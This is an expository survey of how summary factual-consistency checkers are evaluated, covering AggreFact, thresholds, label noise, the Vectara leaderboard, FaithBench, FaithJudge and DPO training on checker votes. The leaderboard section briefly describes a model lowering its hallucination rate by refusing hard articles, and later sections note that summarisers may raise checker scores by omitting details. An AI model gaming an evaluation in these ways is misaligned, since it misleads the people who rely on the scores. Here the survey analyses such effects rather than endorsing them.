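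A pooled score hides the decline because 70% of the CNN/DailyMail test summaries come from the old group. QAFactEval's average across the three groups, weighted by number of summaries, is 75.6%, 14 points higher than its score on the newest systems. A checker can therefore rank higher on a pooled score by getting better at finding errors that current summarisers no longer make.

The age groups also differ in who labelled them, so part of the decline could come from the annotators. Comparing the groups within a single dataset holds the annotators constant. Three datasets cover all three groups, but one of them, Polytope, has only 34 summaries from the newest systems. In the other two, QAFactEval falls from 77.3% to 54.7% (FRANK) and from 81.4% to 65.2% (SummEval, which experts rated), so its decline is well supported. SummaC-Conv falls from 72.8% to 60.1% in FRANK but rises slightly in SummEval,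 from 80.1% to 82.7%, so the evidence that it performs worse on newer summaries is weaker.

Polytope also slightly distorts the results for the newest group. Every checker's score on Polytope's 34 summaries in that group is a multiple of 1/34, which would be very unlikely unless all 34 had the same label. If they were all faithful, a checker could get a perfect score by labelling every summary faithful. Leaving them out raises QAFactEval's score for the group only from 61.6% to 63.5%.

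The XSum columns are much less useful for judging the effect of a summariser's age. All the old and early-Transformer summaries come from the study by Maynez and colleagues, and all the newest ones come from other datasets, so a change in the checkers' scores could be due to either the systems or the annotators. DAE, which checks grammatical links, leads on the newest XSum summaries but comes last on the newest CNN/DailyMail ones. It was trained on the XSum annotations of Maynez and colleagues, which is also why Tang and colleagues left out its results for the older XSum systems.

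They also tested ChatGPT as a judge, using four prompts from 2023. The results are dated, but they show how much the prompt mattered at the time. On the newest CNN/DailyMail summaries, ChatGPT scored 66.2% when it answered yes or no, 49.7% when it reasoned first, 55.8% when it gave one to five stars and 48.0% when it gave a mark out of 100. On XSum summaries from early Transformers, the star ratings scored 70.6%, the best result in that group.

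### Where to draw the line

All five trained checkers produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold a summary must reach to pass. Suppose a checker gives every faithful CNN/DailyMail summary 0.9 and every unfaithful one 0.6. On XSum, where summaries share fewer words with the article, it gives 0.5 and 0.2. A threshold of 0.75 classifies every CNN/DailyMail summary correctly but rejects every XSum summary, while 0.35 works perfectly on XSum but passes every CNN/DailyMail summary. At 0.55, the checker passes all the CNN/DailyMail summaries and rejects all the XSum ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50% on both.

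Real checkers show the same pattern, and the best thresholds were on average higher for CNN/DailyMail. The results by age used a separate threshold for each dataset and age group, chosen on validation data. Tang and colleagues then tested the newest summaries again with a single threshold for each checker. On CNN/DailyMail, the ranking changed completely:

| Checker | Separate thresholds | Single threshold |
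|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 70.3% | 61.0% ± 3.9 |
| ChatGPT, yes or no | 66.2% | 56.3% ± 2.9 |
| QuestEval | 63.7% | 70.2% ± 3.2 |
| SummaC-ZS | 63.3% | 64.0% ± 3.8 |
| QAFactEval | 61.6% | 67.8% ± 4.1 |
| DAE | 59.4% | 65.4% ± 4.4 |

SummaC-Conv drops from first to last among the trained checkers. QuestEval moves into first, but its lead over the other trained checkers is not statistically significant. On XSum, DAE stays first with 70.2%.

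The thresholds cannot be the only cause, because ChatGPT's score also falls by ten points and a yes-or-no answer has no threshold. Unless the researchers ran ChatGPT again, its verdicts were the same both times and only the calculation changed. The first column is an average over four datasets, weighted by size, while the second appears to pool all the summaries. In a dataset with very few unfaithful summaries, one or two verdicts can change the balanced accuracy a lot, so the two calculations can give quite different results.

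Four of the five trained checkers scored higher with a single threshold, even though separate thresholds ought to help because each suits its own dataset. The change in calculation may explain some of this. The validation sets were also small. FRANK had only 75 summaries from the newest systems for choosing a threshold, and Polytope had only 34, so the best threshold for those summaries could easily be a poor one for others.

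*TRUE* avoids the choice by using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen faithful summary scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one. The imaginary checker above has an AUC of 100% on each dataset alone, but 75% on an equal mixture of the two. Averaged over nine datasets, including some of dialogue and paraphrases, a large entailment model scored 81.5%, SummaC-ZS 81.4% and a question-answering checker 80.7%. Averaging the three checkers' scores for each text raised this to 86.0%, so the two families must make partly different mistakes.

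AUC compares checkers more fairly, but anyone who uses a checker to block bad summaries still needs a threshold. Comparing summarisers by their average checker scores is also unreliable. *Verify with Caution* (2025) found that checkers misjudge the accuracy of different systems by inconsistent amounts, so a checker may rank a less accurate system higher.

### Misused names and invented names

Tang and colleagues also measured how many errors of each type the checkers caught. Their scheme classifies errors as intrinsic or extrinsic and by whether they occur in a noun phrase or a predicate. They used only summaries with one type of error. The table gives the percentage of summaries with a noun-phrase error that each checker rejected.

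| Checker | CNN/DailyMail: misused (183) | CNN/DailyMail: invented (220) | XSum: misused (196) | XSum: invented (434) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | 59.6 | 67.7 | – | – |
| QuestEval | 62.8 | 72.3 | 33.2 | 40.6 |
| SummaC-ZS | 66.1 | 81.8 | 50.0 | 48.6 |
| SummaC-Conv | 62.8 | 76.4 | 54.1 | 64.5 |
| QAFactEval | 56.3 | 79.1 | 66.8 | 55.1 |

On CNN/DailyMail, every trained checker caught a larger share of the invented phrases than of the misused ones, and QAFactEval had the largest gap, at 23 points. The example of the exchanged teams suggests that an invented name may be easier to catch because, unlike a misused one, it has no match in the article. But QAFactEval did better on misused phrases on XSum, so this cannot be the whole explanation. The four checkers with results on both datasets also caught a smaller share of invented phrases on XSum, by 12 to 33 points.

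The breakdown does not cover false alarms, so a checker could do well on it by rejecting nearly every summary. When ChatGPT reasoned before answering, it caught between 77% and 94% of the XSum errors, depending on the type, but its balanced accuracy on XSum was only 50% to 61%. If it caught 80% of the errors and had a balanced accuracy of 56%, it would have accepted only 32% of the faithful summaries.

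The breakdown also provides little evidence about the newest systems, which wrote only about a tenth of these summaries. Their errors may be harder to catch than errors of the same type from older systems.

### One summary, two labels

Some of the nine datasets overlap, so different annotators' labels for the same summary can be compared. Tang and colleagues found 100 summaries that were labelled faithful in one dataset and unfaithful in another. Of these, 98 were XSum outputs on which FRANK and the dataset from Maynez and colleagues differed. The other two were labelled differently in FRANK and SummEval. Tang and colleagues settled all 100 by their own judgement.

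The paper doesn't say how many summaries the datasets had in common, but its counts allow an estimate. FRANK contains about 1,000 XSum summaries, and AggreFact lists none of them under FRANK's name, presumably because they all duplicated summaries from the earlier study. If so, the two groups of annotators disagreed on about 10% of them.

Much of the agreement on the other 90% could be due to chance, because both datasets label about nine in ten XSum summaries unfaithful. Annotators assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree about 82% of the time, so kappa is only about 0.4.

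Some of the conflicts must come from different labelling rules, since only FRANK counted garbled grammar as an error. Nonsensical sentences are also hard to label whatever the rules. In a pilot study by Durmus and colleagues, crowd workers often disagreed about sentences such as one saying that Chelsea beat Chelsea 5-3.

Wrong labels lower the score that a perfect checker would get, especially when one label is rare. Suppose a dataset labels 100 summaries faithful and 900 unfaithful, and 25 labels in each group are wrong. This is a 5% error rate, about what we would expect if each dataset had the wrong label in half of the conflicts. A perfect checker would agree with 75 of the 100 "faithful" labels and 875 of the 900 "unfaithful" ones, so its balanced accuracy would be (75% + 97.2%) / 2, or about 86%. A checker that scored 90% would have to reproduce some of the annotators' mistakes.

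Correcting the 100 conflicts does not remove this limit. Most of the summaries in AggreFact appear in only one of the nine datasets, so errors in their labels could not show up as conflicts, and two groups of annotators can also make the same mistake. Other studies have found many wrong labels by rechecking labels directly. *TRUE* reports errors in 10 of 100 randomly chosen labels, and in 35 of 80 labels that its three best checkers had all disagreed with. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) describes a review of 500 summaries labelled consistent in an earlier dataset, DeFacto. Human annotators found errors in 128 of them, with a language model suggesting possible errors.

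Seo and colleagues measured how much such labels can lower a checker's score. After they cleaned up their sample, all nine checkers scored 8 to 13 points higher. OpenAI's o1, for example, rose from 72.7 to 85.4 on a version of F1 that averages the scores for the two labels. Part of the gain comes from dropping the ambiguous cases, which are difficult for any checker.

The rules often didn't cover these cases. Some claims gave a person's full name where the document gave only part of it, and others rounded a number. Even the researchers agreed on only 52.4% of the suspect cases at first.

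*LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023) also reports shortcomings in existing benchmarks and introduces a new one, SummEdits, which covers ten subject areas and uses a procedure designed to give more reproducible labels. GPT-4, the best model at the time, scored 8% below estimated human performance.

Labels can also favour one design of checker over another. QuestEval, QAFactEval and both versions of SummaC average over questions or sentences, so they give partial credit to a summary with one error. Zhang and colleagues studied whether annotators do the same. They warn that, if they do, a checker may rank first because it is as lenient as the annotators, while a stricter checker scores lower for flagging errors that the annotators tolerated.

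## FaithBench and the Vectara leaderboard: errors by large language models

Large language models have since replaced BART, PEGASUS and T5, the newest summarisers in AggreFact. The best-known error rates for the newer models come from a public leaderboard kept by Vectara, a company that sells software for building AI assistants. When Vectara relaunched it in November 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, with 3.3% of its summaries counted as hallucinated. The more capable Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%. FaithBench contains only difficult cases, checked by people, and even the best model made a clear error in 40% of its summaries. Much of the difference between such figures comes from which articles are summarised and who or what checks the summaries.

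### How the leaderboard works

1. Vectara gives each model every article in a fixed collection and asks for a summary. The model must use only what the article states, without inferring anything or adding its own knowledge. The summary may be at most 20% as long as the article.
2. The company's own checker, HHEM (short for Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model), gives each summary a score from 0 to 1. A score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.
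3. The model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that score below 0.5. Articles it declined to summarise don't count.

Suppose a model summarises 7,623 of 7,700 articles, and 252 of the summaries score below 0.5. Its hallucination rate is 252 / 7,623, or 3.3%, and its answer rate is 99%. A model could lower its hallucination rate by refusing the hardest articles, so Vectara's chart of the top 25 includes only models with an answer rate of at least 95%. Even with this cutoff, a model that refused 5% of the articles, and would have hallucinated on all of them, could show a rate of 3.3% instead of 8.1%.

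Under the instructions, a summary may not add facts that are missing from the source article, even true ones, which is the stricter position in the dispute over such additions. For example, a summary could not call Northfield the league champions unless the article said so.

Like FactCC, HHEM is a trained classifier, not a prompted language model. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* describes that version as better at detecting hallucinations than GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4.

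### Longer articles, higher rates

The original leaderboard, from 2023, used about 1,000 short texts from BBC News, CNN, the Daily Mail, Wikipedia and similar sources. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) report that the median length was 217 words and that a quarter of the texts had 42 words or fewer. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means having a model answer from documents found by a search.) By 2025 the top models' error rates were so similar that the ranking no longer separated them well.

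The new collection has 7,731 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects such as law, medicine, finance, politics and sport. Vectara classes about half of them as highly complex. One example is a page from a technical manual on how a chip's pin settings determine the way it starts up.

Rates at launch were much higher than on the old collection. Mistral Large, DeepSeek V3.2 and IBM's Granite 4 came close behind Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Newer models have since replaced most of these.

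Vectara found that error rates rose with the length and complexity of the article. Part of the rise may be due to longer summaries. Under the 20% rule, a 217-word article allows a summary of 43 words, while an article of 32,000 tokens allows nearly 5,000 words. If each sentence has a 1% chance of containing an error, a two-sentence summary has about a 2% chance of containing at least one, and a 20-sentence summary has about an 18% chance.

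Several of the models above 10% reason before they answer, which is surprising because Yuan and Zhang had found that such models tended to write more faithful summaries. Vectara's ranking isn't a controlled test of reasoning, because the models also differ in size, training, summary length and how freely they reword the article.

### What the checker's mistakes do to the rates

With over 7,700 articles, chance in the choice of articles shifts a rate of 13.6% by less than a point either way. A larger collection doesn't reduce the checker's own mistakes, however, and these enter the rate as follows:

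measured rate = true rate × share of bad summaries caught + (1 − true rate) × share of good summaries wrongly flagged

Suppose HHEM catches 60% of the bad summaries and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. A published rate of 13.6% would then mean a true rate of 20%, since 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.136. A published rate of 3.3% would mean a true rate of about 2.2%. The two models would stay in the same order, but the gap between them would be much wider than the published one.

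Those error rates are hypothetical, and Vectara's announcement gives no accuracy figure for HHEM on the new articles. HHEM scored only 3.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's summaries below 0.5, so it can't have wrongly flagged more than 3.3% of that model's summaries. It may wrongly flag more summaries from a model that rewords the article heavily. If so, even the ranking could be wrong.

Vectara also sells the checker, HHEM, as part of a paid service that includes a tool for correcting hallucinations. Its announcement of the new leaderboard ends by inviting readers to get in touch about both. The company therefore gains if customers believe that hallucinations are common and that HHEM can find them. This doesn't make the rates wrong, but outsiders can't repeat the test because Vectara keeps the articles secret. It has a good reason to do so, since developers could otherwise train their models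 on them.

It isn't clear which version of HHEM scored the old collection. Tamber and colleagues, most of whom worked at Vectara, write that the leaderboard used the free version, while Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* says it used the commercial one.

### FaithBench

Some of the least flattering evidence about HHEM comes from the company's own researchers. Bao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FaithBench*, took summaries by ten language models from the old leaderboard and had people check them. They chose the summaries in four steps:

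1. They ran five checkers on the summaries: the free version of HHEM-2.1, two checkers from Google called True-NLI and TrueTeacher, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo as LLM judges.
2. They classed a summary as challenging if the checkers disagreed about it.
3. They kept the 115 articles with the most challenging summaries, at least seven out of ten for each article.
4. They removed articles that were garbled or unsuitable for the annotators. This left 75 articles and 750 summaries.

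Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, marked every suspect span and gave it one of three labels. The examples refer to the fictional match report.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | contradicts the article, or adds something that is neither supported nor true | Easton beat Northfield 3-1. |
| Benign | unsupported, but backed by general knowledge or logic, so that a reader would accept it | League champions Northfield beat Easton 3-1. |
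| Questionable | people may reasonably disagree about whether it is a hallucination | Northfield won comfortably. |

Some cases are ambiguous under these definitions. If an article states that water has a smell and the summary calls water odourless, the summary's claim is unwanted because it contradicts the article, but it could also be benign because general knowledge supports it.

At least two people labelled each summary independently, then discussed their disagreements. Their final agreement on whether a summary was consistent with the article or "unwanted" was 0.749 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. It fell to 0.582 when "questionable" was included as a third option. Agreement in the first round had been as low as 0, so the final figures partly reflect how well the discussions went.

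The table shows the percentage of each model's 75 summaries that contained an unwanted span. It then adds summaries whose worst span was questionable, followed by those whose worst span was benign. The last column ranks the ten models by their rates on Vectara's leaderboard.

| Model | Unwanted | Or questionable | Or benign | Leaderboard rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 53.3% | 66.7% | 1 |
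| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.0% | 53.3% | 61.3% | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.0% | 54.7% | 68.0% | 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56.0% | 64.0% | 69.3% | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.3% | 66.7% | 77.3% | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.0% | 61.3% | 82.7% | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.3% | 78.7% | 85.3% | 7 |
| Phi-3 mini | 65.3% | 74.7% | 80.0% | 8 |
| Command R | 68.0% | 84.0% | 92.0% | 9 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.3% | 77.3% | 84.0% | 10 |

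Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rank depends on whether true additions count as errors. It ties for third place when only unwanted errors count but drops to seventh when benign additions count too, because 21% of its summaries contained nothing worse than a benign addition. The strict leaderboard placed it sixth.

Small differences in the table mean little. GPT-4o, for example, is ahead of GPT-3.5-Turbo on unwanted errors by only three summaries. The percentages also come from a slightly strict rule, which counted a summary as unwanted if even one annotator labeled it that way. Under this rule, 424 of the 750 summaries were unwanted. Tamber and colleagues later used the majority label instead and counted 396.

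### Why the checkers score about 50%

Bao and colleagues also tested checkers against the human labels, counting unwanted and questionable summaries as hallucinated. Most had a balanced accuracy not far above 50%. HHEM-2.1 scored 55.3%, its free version 52.0%, and GPT-4o with a simple prompt 56.2%. RAGAS, which splits the summary into separate claims and here used GPT-4o to check them, scored highest at 62.3%.

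These figures are a poor guide to how the checkers do on ordinary summaries. Suppose two checkers each judge 900 of 1,000 summaries correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 810 summaries and both are wrong on 10, so they disagree on the other 180. Each checker is right on 90 of those. A checker that is right 90% of the time overall is therefore right only 50% of the time on a test made up of the disagreements.

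FaithBench consists mostly of summaries on which its five checkers disagreed, though up to three of the ten summaries for each article could be ones on which they agreed. The effect is still clear in Tamber and colleagues' comparison of the same checkers on four datasets. They left out the benign and questionable summaries, which made FaithBench a little easier than in the original test. The table gives each checker's balanced accuracy in judging whole summaries.

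| Checker | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1, free version | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 83.2% | 75.6% | 63.3% |

The AggreFact column covers only the newest summarisers in that collection. RAGTruth contains summaries by language models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, and this part of TofuEval contains summaries of meetings. GPT-4o scores 18 to 23 points lower on FaithBench than on these datasets. MiniCheck scores at least 23 points lower, although it was not used to choose FaithBench's summaries, so the cases on which the original five checkers disagreed are hard for other checkers too.

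HHEM's result on RAGTruth is more worrying for the leaderboard than its result on FaithBench. It scored only 64.4% on RAGTruth, even though nobody picked those summaries to confuse it and its training data included other examples from the same dataset. The larger commercial checker may do better. The two LLM judges did best on average, which fits an earlier survey, *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025), where LLM judges were commonly the method that agreed best with people.

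On FaithBench, checkers usually erred by passing bad summaries. For nine of the 13 checkers, more than 70% of the mistakes were summaries with unwanted hallucinations classified as consistent. This is partly because more than half of the summaries contained unwanted hallucinations, but some checkers also passed nearly everything. True-NLI's F1 scores for good and bad summaries averaged 28.5%, close to the 25% that a program would get by approving all 750 summaries.

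This helps explain why splitting a summary into claims worked well. A checker flags more summaries when every claim has to pass, which helps if it has been too lenient. Tamber and colleagues found that splitting raised the free HHEM's score from 52.6% to 66.7% on FaithBench but lowered it from 69.4% to 60.9% on TofuEval.

Bao and colleagues found that a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning made all four OpenAI judges worse, and suggested that reasoning introduced errors into their judgments. The later test casts doubt on that explanation. GPT-4o scored 65.9% on FaithBench with a prompt from the same source as the reasoning prompt, Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark, and 62.5% with the prompt that Bao and colleagues had called simple. However, Tamber and colleagues describe the lower-scoring prompt as the one that asks for reasoning. The tests also differed in their exact wording and choice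 of summaries, so the effect of reasoning on a judge is still unclear.

### FaithJudge: showing the judge other people's corrections

An LLM judge normally gets only the article and the summary. Tamber and colleagues built FaithJudge, which also gives the judge other models' summaries of the same article, along with human annotations of those summaries. The annotations mark each hallucinated span, label it and refer to the relevant passages in the article.

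The method gives the judge the mistakes marked in earlier summaries of the same article, so it doesn't have to identify every likely error on its own. For example, if three earlier summaries of the match report confused Ruiz with Lind, those mistakes direct the judge to check who scored.

To test this, the researchers took each FaithBench summary in turn and gave the judge the other nine. With OpenAI's o3-mini as judge, balanced accuracy rose to 84.0%, from 68.8% with the best ordinary prompt. The published counts show how the judge handled each kind of summary:

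| Human label | Judge accepted | Judge rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 176 | 27 |
| Benign | 50 | 34 |
| Questionable | 29 | 38 |
| Unwanted | 74 | 322 |

The judge caught 81.3% of the unwanted summaries (322 of 396) and accepted 86.7% of the consistent ones (176 of 203), for a balanced accuracy (the average of the two) of 84.0%. This figure excludes the benign and questionable summaries, and the judge split each of those groups fairly evenly between consistent and hallucinated. When the researchers counted both groups as hallucinated, balanced accuracy was 77.6% on the slightly smaller set of articles in their own leaderboard.

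The examples raised GPT-4o's score from 65.9% to 79.5% but left that of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, at about 61%. With extra examples, o3-mini caught more of the errors but also raised a few more false alarms.

A judge with 84% accuracy does well on such hard cases but still distorts the measured error rate. It catches 81.3% of bad summaries and wrongly flags 13.3% of good ones, so by the formula above it will undercount a model's errors if the true rate is over about 42% and overcount them if the rate is lower. Tamber and colleagues noticed the undercounting for Command R, Mistral and Qwen. A model with a true rate of 5% would get a measured rate of about 17%, mostly from false alarms. The judge would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary articles, but the overcounting grows as models improve.

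The labels also take a lot of work to produce. At least two trained readers labelled each of FaithBench's 750 summaries and then discussed them, but the summaries cover only 75 articles. FaithJudge needs labelled summaries of the same article, so it can't check a summary of a news story published this morning. It can only compare models on articles whose summaries people have already labelled. Those articles and their annotations are public, so developers could train on them.

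Newer models may also avoid the errors in the examples and make different ones. In the test, the nine labelled summaries came from the same group of models as the tenth, so the 84.0% doesn't measure how well the judge would do on a newer model's summaries.

Tamber and colleagues also support FaithJudge by comparing its ranking of ten models with the human annotations. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, FaithJudge ordered six differently from the annotations, and the HHEM leaderboard ordered 16 differently. But the leaderboard ranks in the FaithBench paper (last column of the table above) reverse only five pairs when all three labels count. According to Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, the checker changed from HHEM-1.0 to HHEM-2.1, so the two papers may have used different versions of the ranking. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the comparison is weak evidence that HHEM ranks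 models badly.

### One model, several error rates

Tamber and colleagues used FaithJudge, with the same judge throughout, to grade newer models on 72 of the FaithBench articles and 150 articles from RAGTruth. They also counted a response as hallucinated if it failed to summarise the article at all.

| Model | FaithBench articles | RAGTruth articles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29% | 7% |
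| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 10% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 13% |

GPT-4o's error rate is 40% or 10%, depending on the articles. Even the lower figure probably overstates the rate in ordinary use, because the researchers had dropped every RAGTruth article on which none of the original models made a labelled error.

Changing the judge makes a similar difference. Three judges graded 511 responses by o3-mini, which included answers to questions and descriptions of businesses as well as summaries. Gemini 2.0 Flash found hallucinations in 29 of them (6%), o3-mini itself in 64 (13%) and Llama 4 Maverick in 94 (18%). Yet all three judges ranked Llama 4 Maverick last of the three models, and they differed only on whether Gemini or o3-mini came first. Gemini and Llama found different numbers of faults in each model's responses, but no judge ranked itself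 higher than the other two ranked it, so self-preference doesn't seem to explain the spread.

A statement such as "GPT-4o hallucinates in 10% of summaries" therefore means little unless readers know which articles were summarized and which judge graded the summaries. Model rankings are more stable than hallucination rates, at least when the same judge grades every model on the same articles.

### How much of this is about news?

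The old leaderboard drew heavily on news but also included encyclopedia entries and passages from fact-checking datasets. Some passages were designed to mislead models, for example by combining facts about two unrelated people in the same profession to see whether a model would confuse them. News stories are seldom written to cause this confusion, so FaithBench, which took its articles from the same collection, may contain more mistaken identities than summaries of ordinary news would.

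FaithBench probably contains too few errors about sport. In a trial run, many of the sports articles required knowledge of European sports terms that the annotators didn't have, and Bao and colleagues removed such articles. Yet match reports are full of names and scores that a summary can get wrong.

The 2025 leaderboard includes articles on sport and politics, but also technical manuals, which are not news. Vectara gives an NBC News feature about panic attacks as an example of its simpler material, and the models had lower hallucination rates on simple and short articles. Their rates on ordinary news stories, as measured by HHEM, are therefore probably lower than their overall rates.

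*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of newer models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5) on five datasets. Three people rated each set of summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' on faithfulness and on how informative they were. On coherence, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human summaries.

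In some earlier studies, people preferred the models' summaries to human ones. Liu and colleagues argue that people in these studies gave one overall verdict, which let fluent writing make up for missing or mistaken content. Readers in their own study also gave an overall ranking, but still placed the human summary above any given model's 66% to 90% of the time. Differences in the articles and reference summaries must therefore also matter. The five datasets cover long documents, scientific articles, video, European law and groups of related articles, so the result doesn't measure everyday news summaries.

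The researchers then used four automatic methods to split the summaries into small claims and check them against outside sources. This tests whether claims are factual, not whether they are faithful to the source document. Human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher on average than the models' summaries. When only the source document counted as evidence, human summaries fell below the models' average on one dataset, SciNews, whose instructions invite writers to explain technical terms, but they recovered when outside sources were allowed. Liu and colleagues conclude that people more often add true context, while models more often make things up. The automatic methods can be wrong, but all four showed the same pattern.

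### Names, numbers and inferences

HHEM's score and FaithBench's labels do not distinguish a wrong name from a wrong number. FaithBench's annotators wrote a reason for most of the spans they marked, so someone could sort the errors by type, but Bao and colleagues did not use the spans or the reasons to evaluate models or checkers.

In the clearest finding about recent models, Liu and colleagues report that the models' claims were least reliable, compared with those of human writers, when they involved reasoning or combined several pieces of information. For example, a summary might include the claim "Northfield won because Lind was sent off". Northfield did win and Lind was sent off, but the match report contains no claim that one caused the other. A check for names or numbers missing from the match report would not catch this error.

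Other studies from 2026 still report wrong names and numbers, including the cases of the Hibs semi-final and the emperor's 70,000 troops.

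## Training a summariser on the verdicts of several imperfect checkers

Checkers make many mistakes, but their mistakes only partly overlap. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, used this partial overlap to train summarisers. Two weak checkers compared pairs of summaries, and the summariser learned from the pairs on which they agreed. This method changes the network itself, unlike HERMAN's re-ranking, which only chose among summaries a network had already written.

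BART's faithfulness score on XSum rose from 61.9 to 86.6, as measured by a checker not used in training. However, no human raters assessed the summaries, and the trained networks seem to have improved partly by leaving out details.

### From two scores to one preference

The method needs only articles, without reference summaries or human labels:

1. The summariser writes two summaries of an article. One is the top result of beam search. The other is beam search's second choice or the result of greedy search, so the two usually differ by only a few words.
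2. Two checkers score both summaries against the article.
3. Each checker's higher score counts as a vote for that summary. The size of the difference doesn't matter, because the two scales aren't comparable.
4. If the votes agree, the winner becomes the "preferred" summary and the other the "rejected" one. If they disagree, the program discards the pair.

One checker, SummaC-Conv, tests entailment sentence by sentence. Ye, Simpson and Santos Rodriguez (2024) designed the other, SBERTScore, in *Using Similarity to Evaluate Factual Consistency in Summaries*. SBERTScore turns each sentence into a vector, finds the most similar article sentence for each summary sentence, and averages the similarities. It is more than three times as fast as SummaC-Conv.

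Similar sentences can still contradict each other. In one test, a sentence about liking rainy days had a similarity score of 0.72 with its own negation and 0.70 with a sentence about listening to music on rainy days, which did not contradict it.

Here is how the method might treat three pairs of summaries of the match report, with invented scores:

| First summary | Second summary | SBERTScore | SummaC-Conv | Outcome |
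|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana Ruiz scored twice as Northfield won. | Marta Lind scored twice as Northfield won. | 0.84 / 0.79 | 0.62 / 0.15 | first preferred |
| Northfield beat Easton 3-1. | Easton beat Northfield 3-1 before 12,400 people. | 0.90 / 0.96 | 0.95 / 0.20 | discarded |
| Ana Ruiz scored twice as Northfield won. | Ana Ruiz scored twice. | 0.84 / 1.00 | 0.62 / 0.98 | second preferred |

The network learns from the first pair who scored. In the second pair, SBERTScore favours the false summary because it shares more wording with the report, so the checkers disagree and the method discards the pair. Both summaries in the third pair are true, but the method still rejects the fuller one. Unless there is a tie, each checker votes on every pair, even when neither summary contains an error, and the vote may then reward copying or brevity.

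If two checkers each pick the more faithful summary 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on 32% of pairs and be right 94% of the time when they agree (0.64 / 0.68). In the experiment, the filter discarded between 27% and 37% of pairs. But if both checkers reward copying, their mistakes aren't independent, and their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

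The earlier benchmark results don't strongly support combining SBERTScore and SummaC-Conv. In 2024, Ye and colleagues found that accepting a summary only if both checkers passed it gave a balanced accuracy of 77.8%, compared with 77.9% for SBERTScore alone and 78.9% for SummaC-Conv alone. Some other pairs did score higher than either of their checkers alone. The case for this pair therefore depends on the training results.

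### The training objective

The training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*, give its loss in full. For one pair, it is

loss = −log σ(β × [log(P_new(preferred) / P_old(preferred)) − log(P_new(rejected) / P_old(rejected))])

P_old is the probability the network assigned to a summary before this training, and P_new is the probability it assigns now. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to a change from P_old to P_new.

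For the pair about Ruiz and Lind, P_new equals P_old before training, so the bracket is zero and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the Ruiz summary and halves that of the Lind summary, the bracket becomes ln 4, or 1.39, and with β = 0.5 the loss falls to 0.41. Unlike ordinary training on references, training on this loss directly lowers the probability of the false version.

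The loss depends only on how much the likelihood of one summary changes relative to the other's. If the Ruiz summary became half as likely and the Lind summary an eighth as likely, the loss would also be 0.41. The network could then become more likely to write a third summary that no checker has scored.

The formula in the 2026 paper lacks both the minus sign and P_old. Minimising the printed version would favour the rejected summaries, so at least the missing minus sign must be a mistake.

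### Does the gain survive other checkers?

Ye and colleagues trained BART and three larger networks on XSum and on TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with one-sentence summaries. The larger networks, GPT-J, LLaMA 3.2 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, have three to seven billion parameters. The researchers report generating 1,000 pairs, of which 63% to 73% passed the filter.

The table gives the XSum results before and after training. Neither AlignScore (an entailment checker) nor FactCC had supplied training labels. The last column shows how often ChatGPT chose the trained network's summary over the original network's.

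| Network | AlignScore | FactCC | ROUGE-L | Chosen by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 61.9 → 86.6 | 65.7 → 83.3 | 36.4 → 33.9 | 51.4% |
| GPT-J | 59.7 → 75.8 | 62.4 → 80.6 | 25.0 → 22.3 | 44.2% |
| LLaMA | 86.1 → 88.7 | 75.1 → 77.4 | 19.2 → 18.3 | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek | 82.5 → 83.2 | 75.9 → 80.5 | 14.8 → 14.0 | 39.0% |

On TL;DR, the AlignScore gains ranged from 1.8 to 9.3 points. On XSum, BART and GPT-J gained the most. Both had learned from XSum's reference summaries, while LLaMA and DeepSeek were given an instruction instead. A network that has learned to add unsupported details can improve greatly just by omitting them, which may be why a few hundred pairs were enough.

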